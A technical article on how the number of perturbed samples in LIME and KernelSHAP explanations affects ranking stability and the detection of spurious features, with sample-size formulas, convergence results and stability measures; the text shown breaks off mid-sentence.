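# Choosing the number of perturbed samples in LIME-style explanations, and its effect on detecting spurious features

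## How perturbation explanations work and what counts as finding a shortcut

Perturbation explanations are methods for finding out which parts of an input led a machine-learning model to its answer, without examining the model's internals. The software takes one input (a film review, a photograph, a row of a table), makes many altered copies with some parts missing, records the model's prediction for each copy, and works out from those predictions how much each part contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known of these methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants, that 21,343 papers had cited LIME by January 2025.

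Such methods can catch models that are right for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3%. A word like "Posting" is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but there is no reason to expect it to do so elsewhere.

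The person running the method has to decide how many altered copies to make. Each copy requires one query to the model, but with too few copies, the list of important words depends partly on chance. A perturbed sample is one altered copy, and the sample size N is the number of perturbed samples used to explain one prediction. N is unrelated to the size of the training set.

### From one input to a ranking

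LIME first splits the input into d interpretable features, each of which will receive a score. These are the distinct words in a text, the columns in a table, or the superpixels in an image (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour). Each perturbed sample corresponds to a mask, a string of d ones and zeros in which 1 keeps a feature and 0 removes or replaces it. There are 2^d possible masks, so LIME can only try a random selection unless the input is very short.

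LIME draws that selection differently for text and images. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes LIME as picking a number between 1 and d with equal probability, then deleting every occurrence of that many randomly chosen words. Some perturbed samples therefore lose one word and others lose nearly everything. For images, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses a procedure that independently assigns each superpixel a 0 or 1 with equal probability. LIME replaces each superpixel assigned a 0 with a flat patch of its own average colour.

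Tables need extra steps because a column cannot simply be left out. According to its documentation, the Python package LIME by default divides each numerical column into quartiles and draws new values at random, using statistics of the training data. The mask has a 1 wherever the new value falls in the same quartile (or the same category) as the original. A quartiled column gets a 1 in roughly a quarter of the perturbed samples, compared with half for a superpixel.

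The software now queries the model on every perturbed sample and gets back a number, usually the probability of one class. It also weights each perturbed sample by its closeness to the original. For text and images the weight depends only on how many features, s, are missing:

weight = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²) )

Here ν is the kernel width, which controls how fast a perturbed sample's weight falls with distance from the original. At the default of 0.25 (25 in the text version, which multiplies distances by 100), a perturbed sample with half its features missing has a weight of about 0.5, and one with nine tenths missing about 0.02. The weighting has a limited effect for images. When each of 72 superpixels is kept or removed by a coin flip, between 28 and 44 nearly always remain, so most perturbed samples have weights between 0.3 and 0.7, and hardly any are close to the original image.

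LIME then fits the surrogate model, which has an intercept and one coefficient per feature. It chooses these values to minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the surrogate's outputs and the original model's. By default, it uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients. The sum grows with N but the penalty does not, so the penalty has little effect at the usual sample sizes. The coefficients are the explanation, and sorting them gives the feature ranking.

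The Python package sorts features by the absolute value of their weights, so a word that counts strongly against the predicted class can rank above one that counts for it. Image explanations usually highlight only the top positive superpixels. For text and tables, the package returns ten features by default, so a spurious word ranked eleventh does not appear unless the user raises that limit.

### How KernelSHAP differs

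Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept the regression on masks and changed the weights. Their target is the Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. Imagine adding the features one at a time in some order and noting how much the prediction changes when a given feature comes in. The Shapley value of that feature is the average change over all possible orders. Computing it directly takes a very large number of model queries, but Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted linear regression over all masks gives the same answer, provided that a mask with s features on has the weight

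weight = (d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of masks with exactly s features on. With ten features, a mask with one feature on has a weight of 0.1, and a mask with five on has about 0.0014, seventy times less. A mask with nine on counts as much as a mask with one on. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as features disappear.

For the full input and the empty one the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight. The surrogate has to match the model exactly at both. It follows that the intercept and the scores add up to the model's actual prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They point out that LIME's weights are a heuristic choice that does not in general recover the Shapley values, and that LIME therefore violates local accuracy or a second property, consistency. (Consistency means that if a model changes so that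 a feature contributes more, or as much as before, whatever else is present, its score must not go down.)

The SHAP package's KernelSHAP makes a feature "missing" by replacing its value with values from a background dataset and averaging the model's outputs over them. With a hundred background rows, each mask requires a hundred model evaluations, so a KernelSHAP run can need far more evaluations than a LIME run with the same nominal N.

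### The default sample sizes

Most people never set N, so the software determines it. Besides the two Python packages, the table covers the R version of LIME (manual on CRAN), ELI5's text explainer, Alibi (Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page), the GPU library cuML (RAPIDS documentation), and the R package *kernelshap*.

| Software | Method and data | Default N |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (Python) | LIME, text and tables | 5,000 |
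| LIME (Python) | LIME, images | 1,000 |
| R package lime, on CRAN | LIME, data frames | 5,000 |
| ELI5 | LIME, text | 5,000 |
| SHAP | KernelSHAP | 2d + 2,048 |
| Alibi, from Seldon | KernelSHAP | 2d + 2,048 |
| cuML, from RAPIDS | KernelSHAP, tables | 2d + 2,048 |
| *kernelshap* (R) | KernelSHAP | all masks up to d = 8; above that, partly exact and partly sampled |

The LIME defaults are the same for a ten-word sentence and a thousand-word article. The KernelSHAP default increases only slowly with the number of features d, from 2,068 samples for ten features to 3,048 for five hundred. For up to eleven features, it exceeds the number of possible masks (2,048 for d = 11), so sampling is unnecessary. None of the defaults depends on the model. Seldon's documentation encourages users to experiment with the number of samples until accuracy and running time balance, and ELI5's documentation warns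 that good results may require more samples than the default.

The figure of 5,000 also appears in the original paper, where Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with N = 5,000 took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network, took around ten minutes. They used 15,000 samples in their simulated experiments on product reviews.

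Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP package selects ten features by default and fits only those, so every other feature gets a score of zero. This setting matters here as much as N, because anyone who wants to know where a weak feature ranks has to change it first.

### What counts as finding a shortcut

A spurious feature in the data does no harm unless the model has learned to use it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) define a shortcut as a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that should not be expected to hold if the data shift slightly. The rule may depend on a single word or, in cases that are harder to spot, on two words together or in a particular order. For example, sentiment classifiers can learn to rely on phrases like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of a review, although "3" alone does not indicate whether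 the reviewer liked the film.

An explanation does not display rules, only scores for features. So the working criterion is that a method finds a shortcut when the shortcut's features reach the top of the ranking, where a person going through explanations would notice them. Bastings and colleagues measure this in two ways, both of which require knowing the shortcut in advance. (They arrange that by planting shortcuts in the training data.) Let k be the number of features that make up the shortcut. For one input,

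precision@k = (number of shortcut features among the top k) / k

rank = the smallest r such that the top r features include every shortcut feature

and the reported figures are averages over many inputs. For a two-word shortcut, precision@2 is 1 if the two words hold the first two places, 0.5 if only one of them does, and 0 otherwise. The best possible mean rank is 2.

Precision ignores everything below place k, so a word that just missed counts the same as one at the bottom of the list. Bastings and colleagues ran one test on a toxic-comment classifier with a planted ordered pair of words, comparing two ways of computing scores from the model's gradients (how sensitively its output responds to small changes in the input). One method had a precision of 0.60 and a mean rank of 21, and the other had a slightly worse precision of 0.56 but a better mean rank of 13. The first method tended to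 put one word of the pair at the top and the other far down the list. This difference matters to someone trying to reconstruct the whole rule, but not to someone who reads only the top few words.

The ranking also has to account for the sign of the scores. Bastings and colleagues adjusted some methods so that positive scores always meant a contribution towards the predicted class. LIME ranks features by absolute value by default, which can change precision@k even when the coefficients are the same.

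### A model with three words

A small example shows what a larger N can change. Take a text of three words, a, b and c, and a model with the output

f = 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.2bc

where each letter is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. Word a adds 0.6 by itself. Words b and c add 0.2, but only together. The full text scores 0.9, and the masks 110, 101 and 100 all score 0.7. Without a, the mask 011 scores 0.3, while 010, 001 and 000 score 0.1.

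Suppose LIME uses four perturbed samples. To keep the arithmetic simple, we weight them equally and omit the ridge penalty. The surrogate has four unknowns (an intercept and three coefficients), so four suitable masks determine it exactly.

| Masks in the sample | Intercept | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111, 011, 101, 110 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 000, 100, 010, 001 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
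| all eight | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Near the full text, deleting either b or c breaks the pair and lowers the model's output by 0.2. Near the empty text, adding either one alone does not change the output, so both look irrelevant. Across all eight masks, b matters only in the four where c is present, so its coefficient falls between 0 and 0.2. The weight of a is 0.6 in all three cases.

Other draws can change the weight of a as well. The masks 111, 000, 010 and 001 give it a weight of 0.8, because the only sample containing a also contains both b and c. Across all sets of four masks that determine the surrogate, the weight of a ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, and the weights of b and c range from 0 to 0.2. So a always ranks first, while b and c can get zero weight. A very small sample is enough to detect a strong feature that acts separately, but whether it detects weak features that act through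 an interaction depends on which masks are drawn.

Sampling error is the difference between what one run returns and what the method would return with unlimited perturbed samples. In this example, all of it comes from the term 0.2bc, which no linear surrogate can fit. If the model were purely additive, any four suitable masks would give the exact coefficients, and more samples would not change them.

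The limit explanation is what LIME would return with unlimited samples. Garreau and Mardaoui proved for images, and Mardaoui and Garreau for text, that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as N grows, and derived formulas for them. The last row of the table shows the limit for the three-word model with coin-flip masks and equal weights. It agrees with a general result in the image paper that, when the kernel is wide and the model responds only if p superpixels are all present, each of them receives about 1/2^(p−1) of the effect. Each member of a pair therefore receives about half, which is 0.1 for an effect of 0.2.

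KernelSHAP also gives b and c 0.1 each, since b enters after c in half of all orders. Its intercept is 0.1 instead of 0.05, so its terms add up to the model's 0.9, while LIME's add up to 0.85. The two limits differ for longer patterns. KernelSHAP divides an effect evenly among the p features, so each word of a five-word pattern with an effect of 0.2 gets 0.04, compared with about 0.013 from LIME with a wide kernel.

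The limit also depends on the settings. With the default kernel width of 0.25 and coin-flip masks, the formulas give b and c scores of about 0.15 instead of 0.10. With a very wide kernel and the text version's method of drawing masks, b and c score 0.07 and a drops to 0.57. These differences don't come from random sampling, so using more perturbed samples would not remove them. A larger N also would not show that b and c work only as a pair, because a list of separate scores cannot represent that.

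Now suppose that b and c together are the shortcut and a is a legitimate word. With enough samples, a ranks first and b and c share the next two places, so precision@2 is 0.5 and the rank is 3. No sample size improves on these values. This is arguably not an error of the method, since the model does rely more on a than on b or c, but someone who looks only at precision@2 might keep adding samples in the hope of a better score.

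Sampling error can change the ranking substantially if the text also contains twenty words that the model ignores. With unlimited samples, those words score zero and the pair b and c stays just below a. In a small sample, b and c may also score near zero, and chance can lift some of the ignored words above them, so the rank may be 3 in one run and 15 in the next.

Two runs on the same input with the same settings but different random seeds have the same limit explanation, so any disagreement between them is sampling error. Repeating a run can therefore reveal that the sample is too small, and measures of ranking stability are based on this. However, agreement between runs doesn't show that the explanation ranks the shortcut highly. If the limit explanation ranks it twentieth, runs with a large enough N will rank it twentieth every time.

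## Estimating how many samples a first run needs

LIME's surrogate is a linear regression on randomly drawn masks, so the usual formula for the error of a regression coefficient gives a first estimate of N. Using the formula requires one number from a short trial run and a decision about the smallest difference between features that matters.

### The standard error of a coefficient

In the simplest case, a coin flip switches each feature on or off, every perturbed sample has equal weight, and N is much larger than d. Each feature is then on in about half the samples. Its coefficient is close to the model's average output when the feature is on minus its average output when the feature is off, once the surrogate has accounted for the other features.

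What remains is the residual, the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's. Let s be the standard deviation of the residuals (in the weight formulas above, the same letter counted features). The average of N/2 residuals has variance 2s²/N, and the difference between two such averages has variance 4s²/N. Taking the square root gives

standard error ≈ 2s / √N

These residuals are the part of the output that no sum of separate scores can reproduce. The model usually returns the same answer for the same text or image, but the residuals behave like noise because the masks are chosen at random. In the three-word model above, the residual is always +0.05 or −0.05, so s is 0.05 and the standard error at N = 100 is only 0.01.

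Ranking two features depends on the gap between their coefficients. The errors in the two coefficients are nearly independent, so the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of either coefficient, or about 2.8s/√N. Suppose s is 0.3, which is fairly high for a model that outputs probabilities, and the two features have true weights of 0.20 and 0.15.

| N | Standard error of one coefficient | Standard error of the difference | Chance of ranking the two correctly |
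|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 99.9% |

A feature with a weight of 0.6 reliably ranks first at N = 100, because its weight exceeds the next largest by 0.40, nearly five standard errors of the difference. If the shortcut is the strongest feature in the input, 100 samples may be enough to rank it first.

A weak shortcut has to outrank all the irrelevant features. Suppose the shortcut word has a weight of 0.05 and the text also contains 50 words that the model ignores. With 1,000 samples, the shortcut outranks any particular ignored word about 94% of the time. But the largest coefficient that any of the 50 ignored words gets by chance is typically about 0.047, so the shortcut has only slightly better than an even chance of outranking all of them. With 4,000 samples, that chance is above 99%.

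Turning the formula round gives the sample size needed to rank two features whose weights differ by g:

N ≈ 8 (z·s / g)²

where z is 1.64 for a 95% chance of the right order and 2.33 for 99%. With s = 0.3 and g = 0.05, a 95% chance takes about 780 samples. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

A trial run of a few hundred samples on a short input can give an estimate of s. The LIME package returns the surrogate's R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and s is the standard deviation of those outputs times √(1 − R²). If the samples have unequal weights, both R² and the standard deviation should use them. Even without a trial run, s cannot exceed 0.5 because a probability lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error is at most about 1/√N, or 0.032 at N = 1,000. At that maximum, a gap of 0.05 takes about 2,200 samples.

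### How LIME's real samplers differ

The coin-flip assumption is accurate for images. For tables and text, the constant in front of s/√N is larger.

When a table column is divided into quartiles, only a quarter of the perturbed samples match the original, so there are fewer "on" cases to compare with the "off" ones. The variance of the mask entry falls from 1/4 to 3/16, which raises the constant from 2 to about 2.3. Tables also have a second source of residual variation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the sampler first picks a quartile for each column and then draws a random value inside it. Two perturbed samples with the same mask can therefore contain different numbers and get different predictions, so even a purely additive model leaves residuals for tables, though not for text or images.

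The text sampler deletes anywhere from one word to all of them, so if one word has survived, others probably have too. In a long text, the correlation between the presence of any two words is about 1/3, which makes their effects harder for the regression to separate. With equal weights, the constant rises to about 2.45, so a text run needs 1.5 times as many samples as the coin-flip formula gives, before accounting for the kernel.

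KernelSHAP's error also shrinks as 1/√N when it samples masks, but these constants do not apply because it samples mask sizes in different proportions than LIME does.

### Long inputs

The formula so far barely involves the number of features, d, because it assumes that N is much larger than d. When it isn't, 2s/√(N − d) better approximates the standard error for coin-flip masks, since the regression uses up roughly one observation per coefficient. The simpler formula understates the standard error by about a tenth at N = 5d and by almost a third at N = 2d.

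Below N = d + 1 the regression has no unique answer. A text of 200 distinct words explained with 100 perturbed samples gives 100 observations for 201 unknowns, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit perfectly. The ridge penalty then favours small coefficients spread over many words. In a rough calculation with coin-flip masks and equally weighted samples, a word with a true weight of 0.6 gets about 0.3, and part of the difference is spread over the other words as errors of around 0.02 each, positive or negative. This happens even with a purely additive model, for which 201 suitable masks would be enough to recover nearly exact weights. The strong word still stands out, but a shortcut with a true weight of 0.05 would get about 0.025 on average and be indistinguishable from the errors.

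Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on the same input, with 5,000 samples and a wide kernel, and confirmed that the penalty has little effect when the input has few features. The default penalty of 1 gave practically the same coefficients as no penalty, and the coefficients visibly shrank towards zero only when the penalty reached 1,000. Mardaoui and Garreau also leave the penalty out of their analysis of text because documents with a few dozen distinct words have far fewer features than samples, but that reasoning does not cover a document with thousands of words.

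Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, studied a neural network that identifies tumour site and type from cancer pathology reports. The reports ran to as many as 3,000 tokens, and the team used LIME to find the 40 most relevant words in each. At the default of 5,000 samples, the explanations for the same report changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, the team judged that about 50,000 samples was close to the minimum for repeatable results.

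The size of that increase is plausible. The study describes masking words in their context, so each occurrence is a separate feature, and the longest reports could have had close to 3,000 features. For those reports, N − d rises from 2,000 to 47,000, which cuts the standard error almost fivefold. However, the team chose 50,000 by inspection and gives no numerical criterion for "stable", so the figure is more useful as a warning about the default than as a target for other long texts.

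The extra samples raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes, and Dhaubhadel and colleagues estimate roughly 80 hours for 1,000 explanations. At that rate, the 13,000 or so reports behind each of their analyses would have taken about 43 days. They switched to multiplying each word's numerical representation by the model's gradient, which took about 50 minutes for 1,000 explanations. This method requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only query the model can't use it. *Green LIME* (2025) raises the same concern about running time and energy, and proposes choosing the perturbed samples using the statistical theory of experimental design instead of drawing them at random.

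### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The standard-error rule is an approximation. The proofs that LIME's coefficients settle around the limit explanation also give a sufficient N, so a reader might consider using that instead.

The earliest is by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*. For a simplified table version of LIME and a linear model, they proved that with probability 1 − η the error is at most a constant times √(log(1/η)/N). This is the same square-root law as in the rule of thumb. Later theorems cover versions close to the software's defaults, without the ridge penalty, and any model with bounded output. For images and a model that outputs probabilities, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients lie within a distance ε of the limit, with probability at least 1 − η, whenever

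N ≥ 2²¹ · d⁷ · e^(4/ν²) · log(8d/η) / ε²

(for ε below 1). The distance here is the length of the whole vector of errors, including the intercept's.

The factor 1/ε² reflects the same square-root law, so halving the error takes four times the samples. The risk of failure affects N only through the logarithm, so reducing it takes relatively few extra samples. With 50 features, going from a 5% to a 1% risk raises N by less than a fifth. For models whose outputs can exceed 1, the bound also grows with the square of the largest output, because larger outputs bring proportionally larger errors.

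The factor d⁷ comes from how the proof bounds the error in LIME's coefficients. LIME calculates them by multiplying the inverse of a matrix, which records how often features appear together, by a vector, which records how the output varies with each feature. It estimates both from its samples. The proof bounds the matrix's estimation error by a multiple of d/√N, then multiplies this by the square of the inverse's largest possible size, a factor proportional to d², and by the vector's length, which is at most proportional to √d. The product is proportional to d^3.5/√N, and solving for N squares the numerator, giving d⁷.

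The exponential factor arises because the proof in effect allows for every sample having the smallest possible weight. At the default kernel width of 0.25, this is the weight of a copy with every superpixel missing, e⁻⁸ or about 0.0003. The inverse of this weight is raised to the eighth power, giving e⁶⁴. A typical copy, however, has a weight of about 0.5.

For 50 superpixels, an error of 0.1, the default kernel width and a 5% risk of failure, the bound is about 9 × 10⁴⁸ samples. There are only 2⁵⁰ masks, or about 10¹⁵, so computing the limit exactly by querying the model on every mask would take far fewer queries. The theorem proves that the explanation converges, but its bound is too large to help in choosing N. Under the standard-error rule with s = 0.3, the typical length of the error vector falls to 0.1 after about 2,300 samples.

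The theorems for text and tables are no more usable than the one for images. The text theorem has d⁹ and e^(10/ν²) where the image theorem has d⁷ and e^(4/ν²), and e^(10/ν²) alone is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. Garreau and Mardaoui think this difference is an artefact of the proof, and advise against treating it as a reason to take fewer samples for images. The table theorem avoids most of the exponential growth because the default kernel for tables is wide, and Garreau and von Luxburg consider the theorem satisfactory for studying LIME in normal use. However, it still requires around 10²⁰ samples for ten columns and an error of 0.1.

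*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) proves a result with a more realistic form for a different sampler, which chooses each perturbed sample based on the previous ones. The number of queries needs to grow only linearly with d and with the inverse square of the error. The standard-error rule gives the same growth for LIME when the error is measured as the length of the error vector.

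All these results concern the distance to the limit explanation, which may itself be poor. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME with 100,000 samples had larger errors on four benchmarks than two other methods had with 100 samples.

### Narrow kernels and the effective sample size

The rule of thumb assumed equal weights. If most perturbed samples have almost no weight, the regression rests on the few that do, however large N is. The effective sample size measures this:

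N_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

where w is the weight of each perturbed sample. If all weights are equal, it is N, and if one sample outweighs all the others together by a wide margin, it is close to 1. Replacing N with N_eff in the standard-error formula gives a reasonable approximation for weighted runs.

At the default settings, an image with 72 superpixels keeps about 97% of its nominal sample size, and a table keeps nearly all of it. A long text keeps about two thirds, so 5,000 samples count as roughly 3,300. This loss and the correlation between words bring the constant for text to about 2.9, which changes the 8 in the formula for N to 16. Distinguishing weights of 0.20 and 0.15 with 95% confidence then takes about 1,600 samples at s = 0.3 and about 4,400 in the worst case, s = 0.5. The default of 5,000 is therefore adequate for a gap of this size in a text of ordinary length. The image default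 of 1,000 is adequate at s = 0.3 but not at s = 0.5.

A narrower kernel can change this completely. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg point out that when the width is too small, only copies very close to the original carry weight in the fit. Nearly all of these copies have every feature on, so the surrogate can only fit a constant and misses everything relevant.

In the best-known demonstration of LIME's instability, Tan, Tian and Li (*GLIME*, 2023) explained the same image twice, using 16,384 samples and a different random seed each time. The Jaccard index of the two explanations (the number of top segments they share, divided by the number that appear in either) was below 0.4. For the image classifier ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet photographs, the index for the top 20 segments was still about 0.4 with over 2,000 samples, which means that two lists of 20 would share about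 11 segments.

Tan and colleagues trace the instability to the weights. In their formula, a copy with m segments missing has the weight exp(−m/ν²), where ν is the width. With a width of 0.25 and 20 segments, a copy missing one segment has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two random masks in 100,000 remove at most one segment, so the original image, which LIME includes among its samples, carries practically all the weight. N_eff is therefore about 1 whether N is 1,000 or 16,384. The ridge penalty then outweighs the data and pushes every coefficient towards zero, so the ranking depends on tiny differences that change with the seed.

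This result does not apply to every LIME run at a width of 0.25. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance, while Garreau and Mardaoui analysed the default, cosine distance. A width of 0.25 gives a very narrow kernel with Euclidean distance and a fairly wide one with cosine distance. Anyone who changes the distance measure without changing the width can get an effective sample size of 1, which they can detect by computing N_eff from the weights. Another sign is a surrogate R² close to zero, as in the GLIME experiments at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

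Tan and colleagues propose building the kernel into the sampler. Their method, GLIME, draws masks near the original more often and weights all masks equally, whereas LIME draws masks evenly and then gives most of them negligible weight. In the GLIME-Binomial version, each segment stays on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/ν²)), and the limit explanation is the same as LIME's if the penalty is rescaled to match. They describe the convergence as exponentially faster, based on comparing two theorems of the kind discussed above. Both theorems give upper bounds, which are probably very loose, so the comparison cannot establish how much faster GLIME is. The experiments are better evidence, and in them GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples.

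However, some of that stability may not be meaningful. The table lists ordinary LIME's effective sample size, calculated for 20 segments, alongside GLIME-Binomial's removal rate and measured agreement between seeds.

| Kernel width | LIME: N_eff as a share of N | GLIME-Binomial: chance of removing a given segment | GLIME-Binomial: Jaccard index, top 20, N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 49% | 0.661 |
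| 1 | 2% | 27% | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | practically none | 1.8% | 0.772 |
| 0.25 | practically none | 1 in 9 million | 0.998 |

If the experiments followed the published formula, a run of 1,024 samples at a width of 0.25 would almost never remove a segment, so nearly every "perturbed" sample would be the original image. The coefficients would then be tied, and two runs could agree almost perfectly because the software breaks ties in the same order each time. At a width of 0.5, the sampler removes about one segment in 55, which is enough to learn something about the model, and agreement between runs is a more ordinary 0.77.

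A second version, GLIME-Gauss, reached an index of about 0.91 with 1,024 samples at every width. It adds random noise to the image instead of removing segments, so it measures sensitivity to small changes and has a different limit explanation. To find out what the model does when a suspected shortcut is absent, it is simpler to keep LIME's sampler and widen the kernel until N_eff is several times d. Tan and colleagues found that removing the weights also made LIME more stable at the two narrow widths. Both changes give more influence to copies far from the original, so they also alter the limit explanation.

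## Measuring ranking stability across repeated runs

Repeating the explanation with different random seeds directly measures how much the scores vary. The standard-error rule can predict this variation, but it depends on an estimate of the residuals and on simplifying assumptions about the sampler.

### Setting up the runs

A stability test runs the explainer several times on the same input at each of a few sample sizes N, such as 500, 2,000 and 8,000, with a new seed for each run. Each of these increases in N should halve the sampling error. The test keeps the full ranking from each run and compares every pair of runs at the same N. Five runs give ten pairs, and the average agreement over those pairs is the ranking stability for that input at that N.

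Everything except the seed has to stay the same across runs, including the trained model, the class being explained and the kernel width. For images, it is safest to compute the superpixels once and reuse them, because the Python LIME package also passes the seed to its default segmentation algorithm. For KernelSHAP, the background rows should stay fixed. Two runs with the same seed should match exactly, but this is worth checking. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that KernelSHAP's seed for choosing masks did not control all the randomness when the software sampled masks instead of trying them all.

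Retraining the model between runs would mix variation from training with variation from the explainer, and a larger N can't reduce the variation from training. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's seed separately. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did on their two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones.

Tests that edit the input also need a baseline from repeated runs on the unedited input. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, searched for small word changes that keep a text's meaning and predicted label but alter LIME's ranking. In one description of symptoms, replacing two words moved "joint" from third place to eleventh. On IMDB film reviews, 72% to 75% of the top five words remained after such edits. But only 82% to 83% remained when the review was unchanged, a loss that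 Burger and colleagues attribute to LIME's random sampling. Well over half of the loss therefore occurs without any edits, and comparing only the original and edited reviews would wrongly attribute all of it to the edits.

### Four measures of agreement

Spearman correlation compares two complete rankings of d features:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ(difference in rank)² / (d(d² − 1))

A rank correlation coefficient is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The top-k Jaccard index, which the GLIME experiments used, is the number of features that two top-k lists share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so it ignores everything ranked below k.

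Suppose one run ranks five features a b c d e and another ranks them a b d c e. Only c and d have moved, by one place each, so the Spearman correlation is high, at 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. But the top three are a, b, c in the first run and a, b, d in the second, which share two of four distinct features, so the top-3 Jaccard index is only 0.5. If c is the shortcut, a reader who looks at only the top three features will miss it in the second run.

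The top-3 Jaccard index can also be high when the Spearman correlation is low. Suppose a model uses only three words of a 100-word text, and every run ranks those three first in the same order but orders the other 97 at random. The top-3 Jaccard index is then 1, but the Spearman correlation between runs averages only about 0.09.

Selection frequency is the share of runs in which a feature reaches the top k. It is the best measure for finding a suspected shortcut, because it gives the chance that a single run would show the reader that feature. The value of k should be the number of features the reader will look at. For a shortcut of k features, their average selection frequency is also the expected precision@k of one run on that input. For a pair of words, it helps to count the runs in which both reach the top k, since two words that each appear in 80% of runs may appear together in only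 60%.

Sign agreement is the share of runs in which a feature's weight has its more common sign. LIME ranks features by the absolute value of their weights, so a feature can stay near the top while switching between evidence for the predicted class and evidence against it. A reader who sees only one of those runs could be wrong about which label a spurious feature favours.

When no particular feature is suspected of being spurious, the top-k Jaccard index is the better summary. It should be compared with the value expected by chance, because two random lists of k features out of d share k²/d features on average. Spearman correlation is the least useful of the four measures for finding shortcuts, since in a long text it mostly measures the order of words that hardly affect the prediction.

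### How many runs are enough

Published studies commonly use five runs, which give little information about a single input. A feature that reaches the top k only half the time has a 19% chance of reaching it in at least four of five runs. The chance of it reaching the top k in at least 16 of 20 runs is 0.6%. The table covers the case where a feature reaches the top k in every run.

| Runs | Pairs to compare | Lowest selection frequency consistent with a perfect record (95% confidence) |
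|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 55% |
| 10 | 45 | 74% |
| 20 | 190 | 86% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 94% |

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of runs, so 20 runs give 190 pairs. But these pairs share runs and are not independent, so they provide far less information than 190 separate experiments would.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explainer 50 times on 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. They measured how much the scores of neighbouring features in the ranking overlapped across runs, then repeated the calculation with fewer runs. For LIME and SHAP, the results changed little except on a dataset of mobile phones, where five runs made the features look better separated than they were. Five runs per input are probably enough for an average over hundreds of inputs, but around 20 is safer when a decision depends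 on one explanation.

When N is well above d, averaging the scores from five runs gives about the same sampling error as one run with five times as many samples. The average is therefore a better final explanation than any single run, and pairwise comparisons between the runs understate its stability.

Resampling takes even less compute. In *SLICE*, Bora, Terhörst and colleagues take the masks and predictions from one run, draw 10,000 new datasets from them with replacement, and fit a surrogate to each. The spread of the coefficients estimates the sampling error without further model queries. Like the standard-error rule, this method needs N to be well above d.

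### KernelSHAP on reviews and sentence pairs

In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured how the stability of KernelSHAP depends on N. They used Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, to explain the predictions of two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018. One version classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The other classified sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They ran KernelSHAP with five seeds on 500 inputs from each dataset.

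| N | Yelp: Spearman | Yelp: shared tokens in top 5 | MNLI: Spearman | MNLI: shared tokens in top 5 | Yelp: seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 33 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 123 |

All four sample sizes are realistic, since the first three were typical of earlier research and the SHAP package's default is slightly over 2,000. With 25 samples, the rankings were close to random. On MNLI, the top-five lists from two runs shared about 0.96 tokens on average, the overlap expected from two random lists for a 26-token input. With 200 samples, two runs on the same Yelp review typically agreed on only one of the five most important tokens, and even with 2,000 they agreed on only about half. The SHAP package may give more stable rankings than Captum at the same N,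 because it tries all of the most heavily weighted masks before sampling the rest.

Stability also fell as inputs grew longer, and the decline was already marked at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have a large effect on the label, and that a limited sample has many more of them to cover in a longer text.

A simple model of the noise indicates how many samples higher correlations would take. If each score is a fixed value plus independent sampling error, the correlation r between two runs is

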